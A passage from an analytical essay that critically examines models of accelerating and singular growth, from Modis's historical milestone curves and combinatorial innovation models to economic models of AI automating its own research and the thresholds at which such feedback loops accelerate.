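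Modis then fitted curves to complexity against each milestone's number in the sequence rather than its date. This makes his terms confusing, because the curve he calls exponential reaches a singularity when plotted against date. Each gap between milestones on this curve is a little under half as long as the one before, and gaps that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite time. The curve predicted gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years and put all future milestones before about 2026.

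He found that conclusion absurd and preferred a logistic curve (the standard S-curve), in which the rate of change peaked around 1990 and then falls. On that curve, the next milestones would come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. The logistic also fitted somewhat better, but his own figures did not rule out either curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the same points could be the first half of a logistic curve or the run-up to a singularity.

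The exponential version predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis reports in an update of the 2002 paper that none appeared. The updated logistic version predicted a milestone in about 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields. But in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years before that date and 15 years before the original forecast. The later part of his new list is below, with the gaps calculated from his dates.

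| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, agriculture | 8070 BC | 4,620 |
| Wheel, writing | 3450 BC | 2,914 |
| Buddha, democracy, city states | 536 BC | 1,121 |
| Zero, decimals | AD 585 | 928 |
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
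| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 27 (forecast) |

Modis concludes that complexity is peaking about now and that later milestones will be further apart. Yet no gap in his list is longer than the one before it, and the latest completed gap is the shortest. He infers the peak from the slower shrinking of the gaps since 1903 and from the shape of the curve he chose to fit. He adds that the yearly increase in world population follows a similar bell shape about 25 years earlier, roughly the time it takes a newborn to grow up and contribute. But two single-peaked curves are easy to line up when the delay can be chosen freely.

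### What a milestone chart can hide

Even the shrinking gaps may come from how people remember history. Sandberg warns that recent times have left more records and that events close to us can seem more dramatic. If a historian remembers one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so great events seem to come faster towards the present. A historian in 1500 who remembered events the same way would have seen them come faster towards 1500.

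The way Modis merged his lists may strengthen this effect. He sorted the dates into periods that grow longer further back, choosing their lengths so that each would contain one cluster of events. Longer periods in the distant past tend to produce longer gaps there. Modis saw a similar problem in Sagan's list, which scales the history of the universe to one calendar year. Sagan seemed to be finding something to report for each calendar slot rather than recording events wherever they fell.

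The thirteen lists are also not independent. Their compilers learned much the same history, and Modis acknowledges that the first twelve lists influenced the thirteenth, his own. He also supplied some of the dates for other people's lists. Only his list and Sagan's cover the twentieth century, the period that matters most for telling a peak from a singularity. Modis set the margin of error arbitrarily for milestones that appeared on only one list.

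Kurzweil replotted Modis's data to argue for acceleration. In response, Modis attacked Kurzweil's method and the independence of the data. In *The Singularity Myth*, he accuses Kurzweil of failing to check data carefully or estimate uncertainties. Both criticisms also apply to some extent to Modis's own fits.

Kurzweil's chart plots the gap to the next event against the number of years before the present, with both axes logarithmic. Large dating errors barely change the line, because the dates span more than nine powers of ten, from ten billion years ago to five years ago. A date that is wrong by a factor of two moves its point by only about 3% of the chart's width. The time axis also never reaches the present, because it can always be extended from a year ago to a month ago, to a day ago, and so on. When a blogger extended the line in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the singularity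 seemed due immediately rather than in 40 years. Kurzweil replied that extending a chart with two logarithmic axes is not valid, and that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis. He was right, but this also means the chart can't support a forecast of his own.

Some analysts have fitted hyperbolas to milestones on the ordinary calendar. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, give two examples, where t is the year:

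- for the list of Modis and Kurzweil, milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- for a list by the physicist Alexander Panov, milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The agreement on dates is less impressive given that both lists include the origin of life, the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, the control of fire, farming, writing and the industrial revolution. The first formula predicts five milestones between 1995 and the start of 2026, but Modis counts only one. The second predicts a rate of about two a year by the end of that period. The method is hard to refute because nobody has a rule for deciding what counts as a milestone, so a believer could still nominate more events.

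Bellina and colleagues explain the hyperbolas by supposing that existing things combine into new ones, but they do not trust the singularity dates either. The estimated date moves when the last observation changes, and in the discrete versions of their models, where change happens in steps, growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

Other compilers have reached different conclusions. According to Sandberg, Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to five "mindsteps" in human thought, with each gap a quarter of the last, and found that they converge on 2053. D. J. LePoire fitted S-curves to subfields of physics and concluded that physics as a whole had progressed fastest around 1925. Robert Aunger found that the gaps between transitions shortened over the long run but stopped shrinking in the past century.

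### Cities and the need for faster innovation

A study of cities gives a reason why innovations might have to come faster, without relying on a list of great events. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues fitted various measures of cities to population raised to a power β. Measures of wealth and innovation had a β of around 1.2, including 1.27 for new patents and 1.12 for total wages in the United States. Infrastructure had a β of around 0.8, including 0.83 for road surface in Germany. At these values, a city with twice the population has about 2.4 times the new patents but only about 1.8 times the road surface.

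They then asked how a city grows if it spends its resources partly on upkeep and partly on expansion. Sandberg gives the equation as

dX/dt = (Y₀/E) X^β − (R/E) X

Here X is the city's size, Y₀X^β is the resources it produces, R is the resources needed to maintain one unit of size for a year, and E is the resources needed to add one. When upkeep is small, the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^r with r = β. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually absorbs all the resources and growth stops, as it does in an animal. If β is above 1, a city that starts with enough resources to cover its upkeep still heads for a singular date.

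Bettencourt and colleagues argue that the city runs short of resources before that date, and growth then reverses and ends in collapse. To avoid this, the city must innovate to loosen the limit on its resources, which starts a new period of growth with a later singular date. But because the city is now larger, it has less time before its next crisis. That time is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the period. With β at 1.2, each 32-fold increase in size halves the time.

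The equation gives the time by which each innovation must arrive, but not where innovations come from or how long they take. Average growth is super-exponential only if each innovation arrives in time and is large enough. A forecaster who cites the model as evidence that innovation will accelerate has therefore assumed the conclusion. The exponents aren't evidence of this either, because they come from comparing cities of different sizes, not from tracking one city as it grows. The model also leaves out the outcome seen in world population, whose growth slowed without a collapse.

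In chipmaking, the pressure to innovate grows with the cost of innovating. Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson's observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. Like Johansen and Sornette, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, read a hyperbolic trend as a warning that the current pattern will break. But the trend does not show whether a faster technology will be ready when that happens.

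## Checking whether inventions become parts of further inventions

The innovations that the city model requires could be built from earlier ones. The airplane, for example, combined the glider and the internal combustion engine. Inventors can try each new product with all the existing ones, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of products. Whether progress tips over as a result depends on how many combinations work and how hard they are to find.

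### A jump in the number of products

Hanel, Kauffman and Thurner (2005), in *The phase transition in random catalytic sets*, modelled products that yield further products. Suppose 1,000 products are possible but only a few exist. The model works as follows:

1. Draw up a random list of productive pairs, each of which yields some third product. Let q be the average number of pairs that can yield any given product.
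2. Choose some products at random to start with.
3. Make everything that the existing pairs can yield, and add it to the stock.
4. Repeat with the pairs that include at least one new product, until nothing new appears.

If a is the current number of products, b the number one round earlier and d the number possible, the next round adds

(q/d) (1 − a/d) (a² − b²)

The last bracket is twice the number of untried pairs, and the middle one is the chance that a pair's product does not exist yet.

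With q at 5 and 50 starting products, the first rounds add about 12, 6, 4 and 2 products, and the stock stops growing at about 80. With 60 starting products, the additions shrink from 17 to 5 over seven rounds, then grow. The stock passes 200 in round 15 and 600 in round 19, and eventually includes nearly all 1,000 products. The critical starting number is about 55, but if q rises to 6, 50 products are enough. If q is below about 2, the final number rises smoothly with the starting number instead of jumping.

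This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. The control quantities are q and the starting number of products, and the order parameter is the final number of products. The final number jumps at the critical line, unlike in an epidemic. *Studies in the physics of evolution* (2007) finds that it can also jump down, with a diverse system collapsing to low diversity once enough of its products disappear.

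The seven shrinking rounds show that a slowdown does not rule out a later explosion. But nobody can place the real economy on this map, because measuring q would require a list of products that do not exist yet. The model also treats all products as equally good and assumes that none blocks another. The closest evidence comes from *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018), which linked two fields when patents in one tended to precede patents in the other. It found signs of a growing group of fields that feed one another. This supports the idea of a loop but doesn't show how close the loop is to a critical line.

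### A long plateau and a sudden rise

Stuart Kauffman, one of the model's authors, calls the things that are one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". The TAP equation, named after this theory, counts combinations of any number of parts:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

Here M is the number of kinds of goods, μ is the share that goes out of use at each step, C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods from M, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that succeed.

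*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) includes many cases, one of which starts with two goods. In this case, 1% of combinations of two or more goods succeed and nothing goes out of use, so each step adds 0.01 × (2^M − M − 1) goods, where M is the current number of goods. The table counts the start as step 1, and fractional numbers of goods can be read as averages.

| Step | Kinds of goods |
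|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 21 | 2.2 |
| 41 | 2.6 |
| 61 | 3.4 |
| 71 | 4.2 |
| 81 | 8.0 |
| 83 | 26 |
| 84 | hundreds of thousands |
| 85 | a number with more than 100,000 digits |

The explosion still comes if the share of goods that go out of use at each step stays below a critical rate of 0.5%. At 0.4% it comes at step 167, but at 1% it never comes and the goods die out.

Trends are harder to extrapolate in another case, where Cortês and colleagues let each good also give rise to improved versions of itself, at 1% per step, and made only one in a million combinations successful. Growth is then almost perfectly exponential until around step 210, when there are about 17 goods and combinations start to drive most of the growth. The growth rate is 1.01% at step 160 and still only 1.2% at step 200, yet by step 225 the number of goods is astronomical. With a hyperbola, a forecaster can at least try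 to estimate r, but here the earlier record contains almost no sign of the coming acceleration.

A change this abrupt happens only if inventors can combine any number of parts at once. If they combine only pairs, the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2, as in Kremer's model of population. If they combine at most four parts, r approaches 4, and the growth rate climbs for much longer before the explosion.

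Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used the four-part limit in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*. They chose the success rates to match world output since AD 1 and concluded that the industrial revolution needed no special cause. They argued that people had been tinkering in the same way for at least 200,000 years and that a takeoff was certain to happen somewhere. Their result supports the view that one process produced the whole record. But matching a curve that stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply is a weak test, since Hanson's separate eras match it too. The model also does not explain why growth has slowed in recent decades.

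### Which singularities come from the mathematics

Bellina and colleagues derived hyperbolas from the TAP equation and fitted them to world population and output and to two lists of milestones. The fitted curves reach infinity in 2084 for population, 2048 for output, and 2058 and 2016 for the two milestone lists. The researchers consider all four dates artefacts of making the equation's steps infinitely short to get a smooth curve.

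To illustrate this, they ran the first milestone list forward in steps, each lasting until the next milestone. The next two milestones fall in about 2045 and 2065, so the sequence continues past the singular date of 2058. However, their rule makes each gap about a third shorter than the last. The gaps after 2015 are roughly 30, 20, 13 and 9 years, and an endless series of such gaps adds up to 88 years. The stepwise version therefore still has a singularity, in about 2103 instead of 2058, because infinitely many milestones occur before then.

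Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) reached a similar result in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*. In their version, goods appear one at a time after random waits, and the waits have no minimum length. If no goods are lost, the number of goods is certain to become infinite in finite time. In an example that starts with ten goods, this takes 242 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

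A singularity disappears only if the steps have a minimum length, as in Ord's proof about feedback loops. Bellina and colleagues' population model never reaches infinity when it runs in one-year steps, but it still overestimates growth. It predicts about 120 million more people a year at the current population, while the actual increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged about 75 million. A forecaster should ask both whether a product cycle or a training run has a shortest possible length and whether the growth rule holds.

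### More combinations than anyone can test

The discussion so far has assumed that every successful combination appears as soon as its parts exist. Martin Weitzman dropped that assumption in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), where the limit on growth is people's capacity to turn many possible ideas into usable ones. His example was Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials for a light bulb filament.

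The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are viable, testing every pair gives 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 new pairs. After five rounds there are about 1.6 million untested pairs, and after six there are 153 million. If each test costs $1 million, all of US output in 2020, $21 trillion, would pay for only 21 million tests. From then on, growth depends on the research budget rather than the number of untested pairs. Each new technology brings in income, part of which pays for more tests, so the model settles into exponential growth.

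This is also a change of rule at a threshold, but here it ends the acceleration. In the resource-limited phase,

growth rate = p s y / c

where p is the share of tested combinations that work, s is the share of income spent on testing, y is the yearly income from one technology, and c is the cost of a test. A one-off fall in c gives faster exponential growth. If tests became a thousand times cheaper, the US could afford all 153 million in the example. But the following round would bring over a trillion new pairs, and the budget would again set the pace.

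Growth stays super-exponential only if the ratio p/c keeps rising as technology advances. For instance, if the cost of a test halves whenever the number of technologies doubles, r is 2 and the model has a singular date. This can happen in Weitzman's model, but growth can also stop if ideas become harder to combine.

AI could raise p by picking out promising combinations or lower c by automating tests. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* reports that the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl expect such gains to run out eventually, because 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms. So many combinations can't all be checked, but this is a weaker argument against a system that can ignore most bad combinations without checking them, as chess players do with bad moves.

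### When good recipes are rare

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) found another factor that slows technological progress. He treats ideas as recipes, and N ingredients can be combined into 2^N recipes. Recipes differ in quality, and the economy uses only the best one found so far. Once people have tried K recipes, the chance that the next one is better than all of them is about 1/K.

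If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which recipes become rarer by the same factor with each further unit of quality, the quality of the best of K recipes grows in proportion to the logarithm of K. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from a million to a trillion but only doubles the quality of the best one. The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but good recipes are exponentially rare, so the best recipe improves at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients. In the full model, that rate is constant because the number of researchers grows exponentially.

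The cancellation depends on how rare very good recipes are. The table assumes that N grows exponentially.

| Distribution of quality | How the best recipe improves |
|---|---|
| Gompertz (great recipes extremely rare) | by a constant amount each year |
| Normal | exponentially, at half the growth rate of N |
| Exponential | exponentially, at the growth rate of N |
| Lognormal | faster than exponentially |
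| Pareto (great recipes fairly common) | faster than exponentially |

Even in the last two rows the level stays finite on every date, because N does.

Jones's evidence is the number of patents. If great ideas were fairly common, a constant flow of them would sustain steady economic growth. If they are rare, each new record is only a small improvement, so steady growth requires more and more records. US inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits a constant flow, but they received 186,000 in 2019. A count of "breakthrough" patents, chosen for their novelty and influence, rose more than 20-fold over a century. Changes in patent law may explain some of the recent rise, as Jones acknowledges, but growth in academic papers is also evidence of an increasing flow.

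The model also works only if researchers can sift through a rapidly growing number of recipes at almost no cost. Jones replies that they can dismiss most bad ideas, such as chicken ice cream, immediately. If every recipe instead required a costly test, as in Weitzman's model, the two brakes would both slow growth, and it would be slower than exponential.

### What a forecaster would have to measure

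The two most important quantities are p, the share of combinations that work, and c, the cost of testing one. Patent records, the main source of data, cover two centuries. But they leave out failed combinations, so they can't be used to calculate p, and they don't record what each test cost.

Patent codes give a rough measure of how often inventions become new building blocks. The US patent office gives each patent codes for the technologies it uses. According to Bellina and colleagues, the number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, while the number of distinct codes grew only linearly up to 1980. By 2020 there were about 160,000 codes, and their fitted curve implies roughly 821 patents for each new code. They find no singularity in this series even when they treat time as continuous. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, by Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), found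 that between 1790 and 2010 new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate relative to refinements of old ones, while the creation of new building blocks slowed sharply. Although an official code doesn't correspond exactly to a building block, this is evidence that the literal loop, in which products become parts of new products, is weak.

*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) showed that a singularity can arise under some conditions if old inventions stay available for new ones. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, cited by Jones, found that new patents still draw on more than 80% of all technologies ever developed, so obsolescence seems to do little to slow technological progress.

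It is less clear whether new combinations are running out. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Matthew Clancy, 2018) found that patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. Yet Akcigit and his co-authors found that the share of patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to over 75% in recent decades. Both findings can be true because a patent can combine a new set of technologies even if earlier patents had already linked every pair in it.

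Newer methods may help predict which technologies will combine. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the texts describing two technologies become more similar years before a patent combines them. Tracking this similarity could direct researchers to promising pairs and so raise p, but forecasters still wouldn't know how many other pairs would fail. Without records of failed tests, they have to estimate p and c together from how much research each improvement takes.

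## The threshold at which research feeds itself

Some research results make later research easier, as when engineers use one generation of computers to design the next. Past the threshold where this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements, progress accelerates on its own. Alan Turing wondered in 1950 whether a machine could cross such a threshold, and economists now have an equation for it.

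### Turing's atomic pile and Good's explosion

Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor, in answering Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. A neutron that enters a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one new idea on average. He thought a few were "supercritical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

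He gave no answer, and he admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. But the quantity he picked, the average number of new ideas that each idea produces, is a reproduction number like the one for epidemics. His comparison leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, since researchers tend to find the easy ones first. It also concerns ideas within a single mind rather than machines that build better machines. A year later he went further, predicting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

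I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, extended the argument from ideas to machines. Muehlhauser traces Good's argument to 1959, though the commonly quoted version is from 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

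Good's conclusion does not follow without a further premise about how quickly improvements get harder to find. If each gain is only half as large as the one before, every machine still designs a better machine, but the gains fade out like an epidemic with a reproduction number below 1.

### Jones's research equation

Charles Jones, who later wrote the model of recipes, published an equation in 1995 that includes this difficulty. In Ord's notation it is

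dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for crowding, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and allows for rising difficulty. Dividing both sides by A shows its effect:

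(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ / A^β

Each doubling of the technology cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 24% if β is 0.4 and by 43% if β is 0.8. Kremer's model of population is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so it has neither crowding nor rising difficulty.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth in this equation always slows. It stays steady only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, so that λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of technology. Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The returns ratio, λ/β, is the number of times a technology's level doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. If the ratio is 1.5 and the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, technology grows by 15% a year.

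Jones attributed steady growth in the modern economy to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from farming to semiconductors have likewise needed an ever-larger research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

### Letting AI do the research

AI could change where the extra researchers come from. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning the amount of research work it can do with a given amount of computing power. If C is the computing power available, the amount of AI labour is

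L = C A

If a data centre can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers and the software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 2,000. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^r from the first section, with growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. It also makes further progress harder, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns ratio λ/β is above 1.

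In the table, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Returns ratio, λ/β | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second doubling, in months | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Fifth doubling, in months | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Tenth doubling, in months | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| Total time for ten doublings, in years | 5.8 | 10 | 20.2 |

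In the first column, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so the equation reaches a singularity in finite time. In the last column, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

Growth that slows down can still be large. Even in the last column, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in twenty years. A fixed staff of human researchers, with the same β of 0.8 and the same first doubling, would need about 340 years to achieve the same ten doublings. The feedback loop saves that much time without ever reaching its threshold, so evidence that AI speeds up AI research is not evidence that the research will keep accelerating.

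The derivation is narrower than Good's argument because, as Ord points out, it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. A measures how much work the software does, not how clever it is. He suggests that this makes the model something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The model could still be too optimistic, because it assumes that efficiency gains turn fully into extra research and that nothing else slows the research.

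### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject define "r" differently, so forecasters who compare them need to check which definition each one uses. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses it for the returns ratio, λ/β. Both quantities have a threshold at 1 and always fall on the same side of it, so the confusion can go unnoticed.

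The difference between the returns ratio and the growth exponent matters when calculating speed. In the example above, a returns ratio of 1.5 makes each doubling 13% shorter than the last. Someone who mistook 1.5 for the growth exponent would expect each doubling to be 29% shorter and the singularity to arrive in less than half the time.

A forecaster can use the returns ratio to judge whether a fully automated loop would accelerate, but needs λ as well to judge how sharply. For example, a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.2 gives the same ratio of 1.5, but the growth exponent is only 1.1, so each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last.

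### How much of the research AI has to do

So far AI has done either none of the research or all of it. Suppose instead that people and AI systems work together, the human staff stays the same size, and a 1% increase in AI labour raises the total research effort by s%. The number s is roughly the AI share of research, from 0 to 1. The growth exponent becomes

1 + sλ − β

The exponent exceeds 1 when the AI share, s, is larger than β/λ, the inverse of the returns ratio. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the threshold is two-thirds. As s rises from 0 to 1, the exponent climbs from 0.6 to 1.2. Growth changes from slowing to accelerating when s passes two-thirds, which is a phase transition in the sense used here.

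However, the exponent rises smoothly through 1. At a share of 70% it is 1.02, and each doubling takes only about 1.4% less time than the one before. The change would resemble an epidemic with a reproduction number just above 1 more than water turning to steam.

If β is 0.8 instead, the threshold share is 133%, which is impossible. Full automation would speed research up a great deal, but growth would still slow over time. Complete automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for growth to accelerate.

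The formula depends on s staying constant. If some tasks need people, a large increase in AI labour may leave other work waiting for those tasks, and each further increase then adds less to the total. The growth exponent could rise above 1 while automation spreads, then fall below 1 again once people become the bottleneck.

### Why a feedback loop is not enough

Much of the public argument depends on what people mean by "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that some people use the phrase whenever AI models help develop better ones. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or only for research that runs without people. By the first definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and Cunningham and colleagues note that almost any technology in history would qualify.

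Forethought explains the difference with a simple system. It has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once the inputs have doubled to 400, there are three possibilities:

- Output doubles to 40, the system reinvests 4 units, and inputs still grow by 1%.
- Output quadruples to 80, the system reinvests 8 units, and growth rises to 2%.
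- Output rises only to 30, the system reinvests 3 units, and growth falls to 0.75%.

All three systems have a positive feedback loop, but only the second accelerates. Showing that AI helps build better AI establishes that a loop exists, but a forecaster still has to find out which of the three systems it resembles.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the loop into two parts. One is the direct effect of existing technology on further research, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. Its strength is the product of its links' strengths. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the core loop has a strength of 0.4. A weak link therefore weakens the core loop unless the other links are strong enough to compensate.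 Growth accelerates if the two parts add up to more than 1.

The links can also weaken as progress continues, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and even making it infinitely efficient would only double the overall efficiency. Progress would accelerate at first and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

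A spurt could also stay narrow if AI became very good at finding faster algorithms, where a computer can check each result, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Software efficiency would then accelerate, but most measures of AI's usefulness would not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a real possibility but don't predict it, and METR doesn't think the evidence for any of these brakes is overwhelming.

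Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose estimating the exponent from data on AI with a logarithmic plot, much like the one for long-run history. Their proof of a singularity requires the exponent to stay above 1. Ord warns that measuring it over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because the exponent may change later.

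### Loops through chips and revenue

The calculation above held computing power fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek included both effects in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research. In their model, progress in one research sector can make research in another more productive, which they call technological feedback. Economic feedback comes from higher output, part of which goes into more research and computing power.

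Extra feedback loops matter because, in a simple model, their returns ratios add up, as Forethought also notes. Suppose software research has a returns ratio of 0.6 and chip research has a ratio of 0.3. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but AI labour depends on both, because better chips and better software each let a data centre run more AI researchers. When cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.6 times and chip performance 0.3 times, so AI labour doubles 0.9 times.

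Now suppose that a 1% increase in AI labour raises economic output by 0.15%, and that companies spend a constant share of output on chips. In the long run this adds another 0.15, which brings the total to 1.05. The three loops together accelerate, but any one or two of them alone would not.

The paper's general condition for explosive growth works for any number of sectors. It starts from a table that records, for every pair of quantities, how much a 1% increase in one speeds up the growth of the other. The table's dominant eigenvalue is a single number that measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own growth, and growth is explosive if it is above 1. In the example with software and chips alone, it is below 1, and adding the loop through revenue raises it above 1. Links that run only one way add nothing to the eigenvalue because the gains don't feed back. This would be the case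 if better chips helped software research but better software did nothing for chips.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article on the model, puts the threshold at only 13% of tasks automated. This low figure depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that each task keeps a constant share of influence on total output, however abundant the others become, so tasks that only people can do never become bottlenecks. With real bottlenecks, AI labour would have less influence on output as it became plentiful, and growth would trail off. The article accepts that bottlenecks matter but argues that AI could offset them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

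The calibrated simulation in the paper reaches a singularity within six years. For that to happen, the loops must carry the system well past the threshold, because a system just past it accelerates very slowly. In the single-loop equation, with a first doubling of one year, the singularity is 7.7 years away if the growth exponent is 1.2 and 145 years away if it is 1.01. Small errors in the measured strength of the loops can therefore move the date by generations.

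Adding the loops together also hides their different speeds. New software can spread through a laboratory in days, but designing a chip and building a factory for it takes years. Cunningham and colleagues left the larger economic loops out of their main calibration partly because those loops are slower. The loops may together meet the long-run condition well before the slow ones have time to contribute.

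### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, returned to Turing's question and asked how much further improvement a small improvement causes. He defined a reproduction number for AI research as

R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research if nothing is wasted. The fraction transmitted, χ, is how much of that gain reaches the next generation of models. The hardening of the frontier, σ, is how much harder that improvement makes the next one. The threshold is 1, as in an epidemic.

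Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. On that scale, the fully automated version of Jones's equation has a gain of λ and a hardening of β, so R is the returns ratio, λ/β, multiplied by the fraction of gains transmitted. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and all the gains are transmitted, R is 1.5. If only 60% are transmitted, R is 0.9 and the loop no longer amplifies.

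Such losses might occur if AI systems write more code than people can review, or propose more experiments than a laboratory has the computing power to run. Burtsev stresses that the fraction transmitted depends on the whole development process. It could be high in a laboratory with many human staff who quickly check and adopt what the AI systems produce, and low in a fully autonomous system if most of its output fails testing. This fraction is more useful to forecasters than the share of code that AI writes, which can rise to nearly 100% but doesn't measure how much of that code improves the next model.

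### How the threshold can pass unnoticed

Burtsev's formula does not include the speed of research. If a laboratory doubles its budget and progresses twice as fast, the benefits of each improvement arrive sooner, but further progress also becomes harder sooner. The two effects cancel, so R does not change. A well-funded laboratory with R at 0.5 could therefore progress much faster than a poor one with R at 1.2.

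If one of two identical laboratories gets a small extra improvement today, its lead will grow if R is above 1. Just above that threshold, the growth can be very slow. Suppose R is 1.1, an improvement takes half a year to produce better research, and research proceeds at the starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios. By his equations, the lead would take about 87 years to double. Nobody could detect that in a few years of data, so progress in a system that had just crossed the threshold would look ordinary.

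Faster research would make the amplification easier to see, but only up to a point. At ten times that pace, the lead would double in about 12 years. At any pace, it could not double in less than 3.6 years, because each trip round the loop multiplies it by 1.1 at most. Burtsev expresses this limit as a maximum growth rate of

ln(R)/τ

where τ is the delay, or generation time. Beyond that, only a larger R or a shorter cycle speeds the amplification up.

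A forecaster can't read R from a curve of AI progress, because the curve may be steep due to spending, or may still be gentle after the feedback loop has crossed the threshold. Burtsev suggests checking whether each gain in AI research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one.

### Four illustrative scenarios

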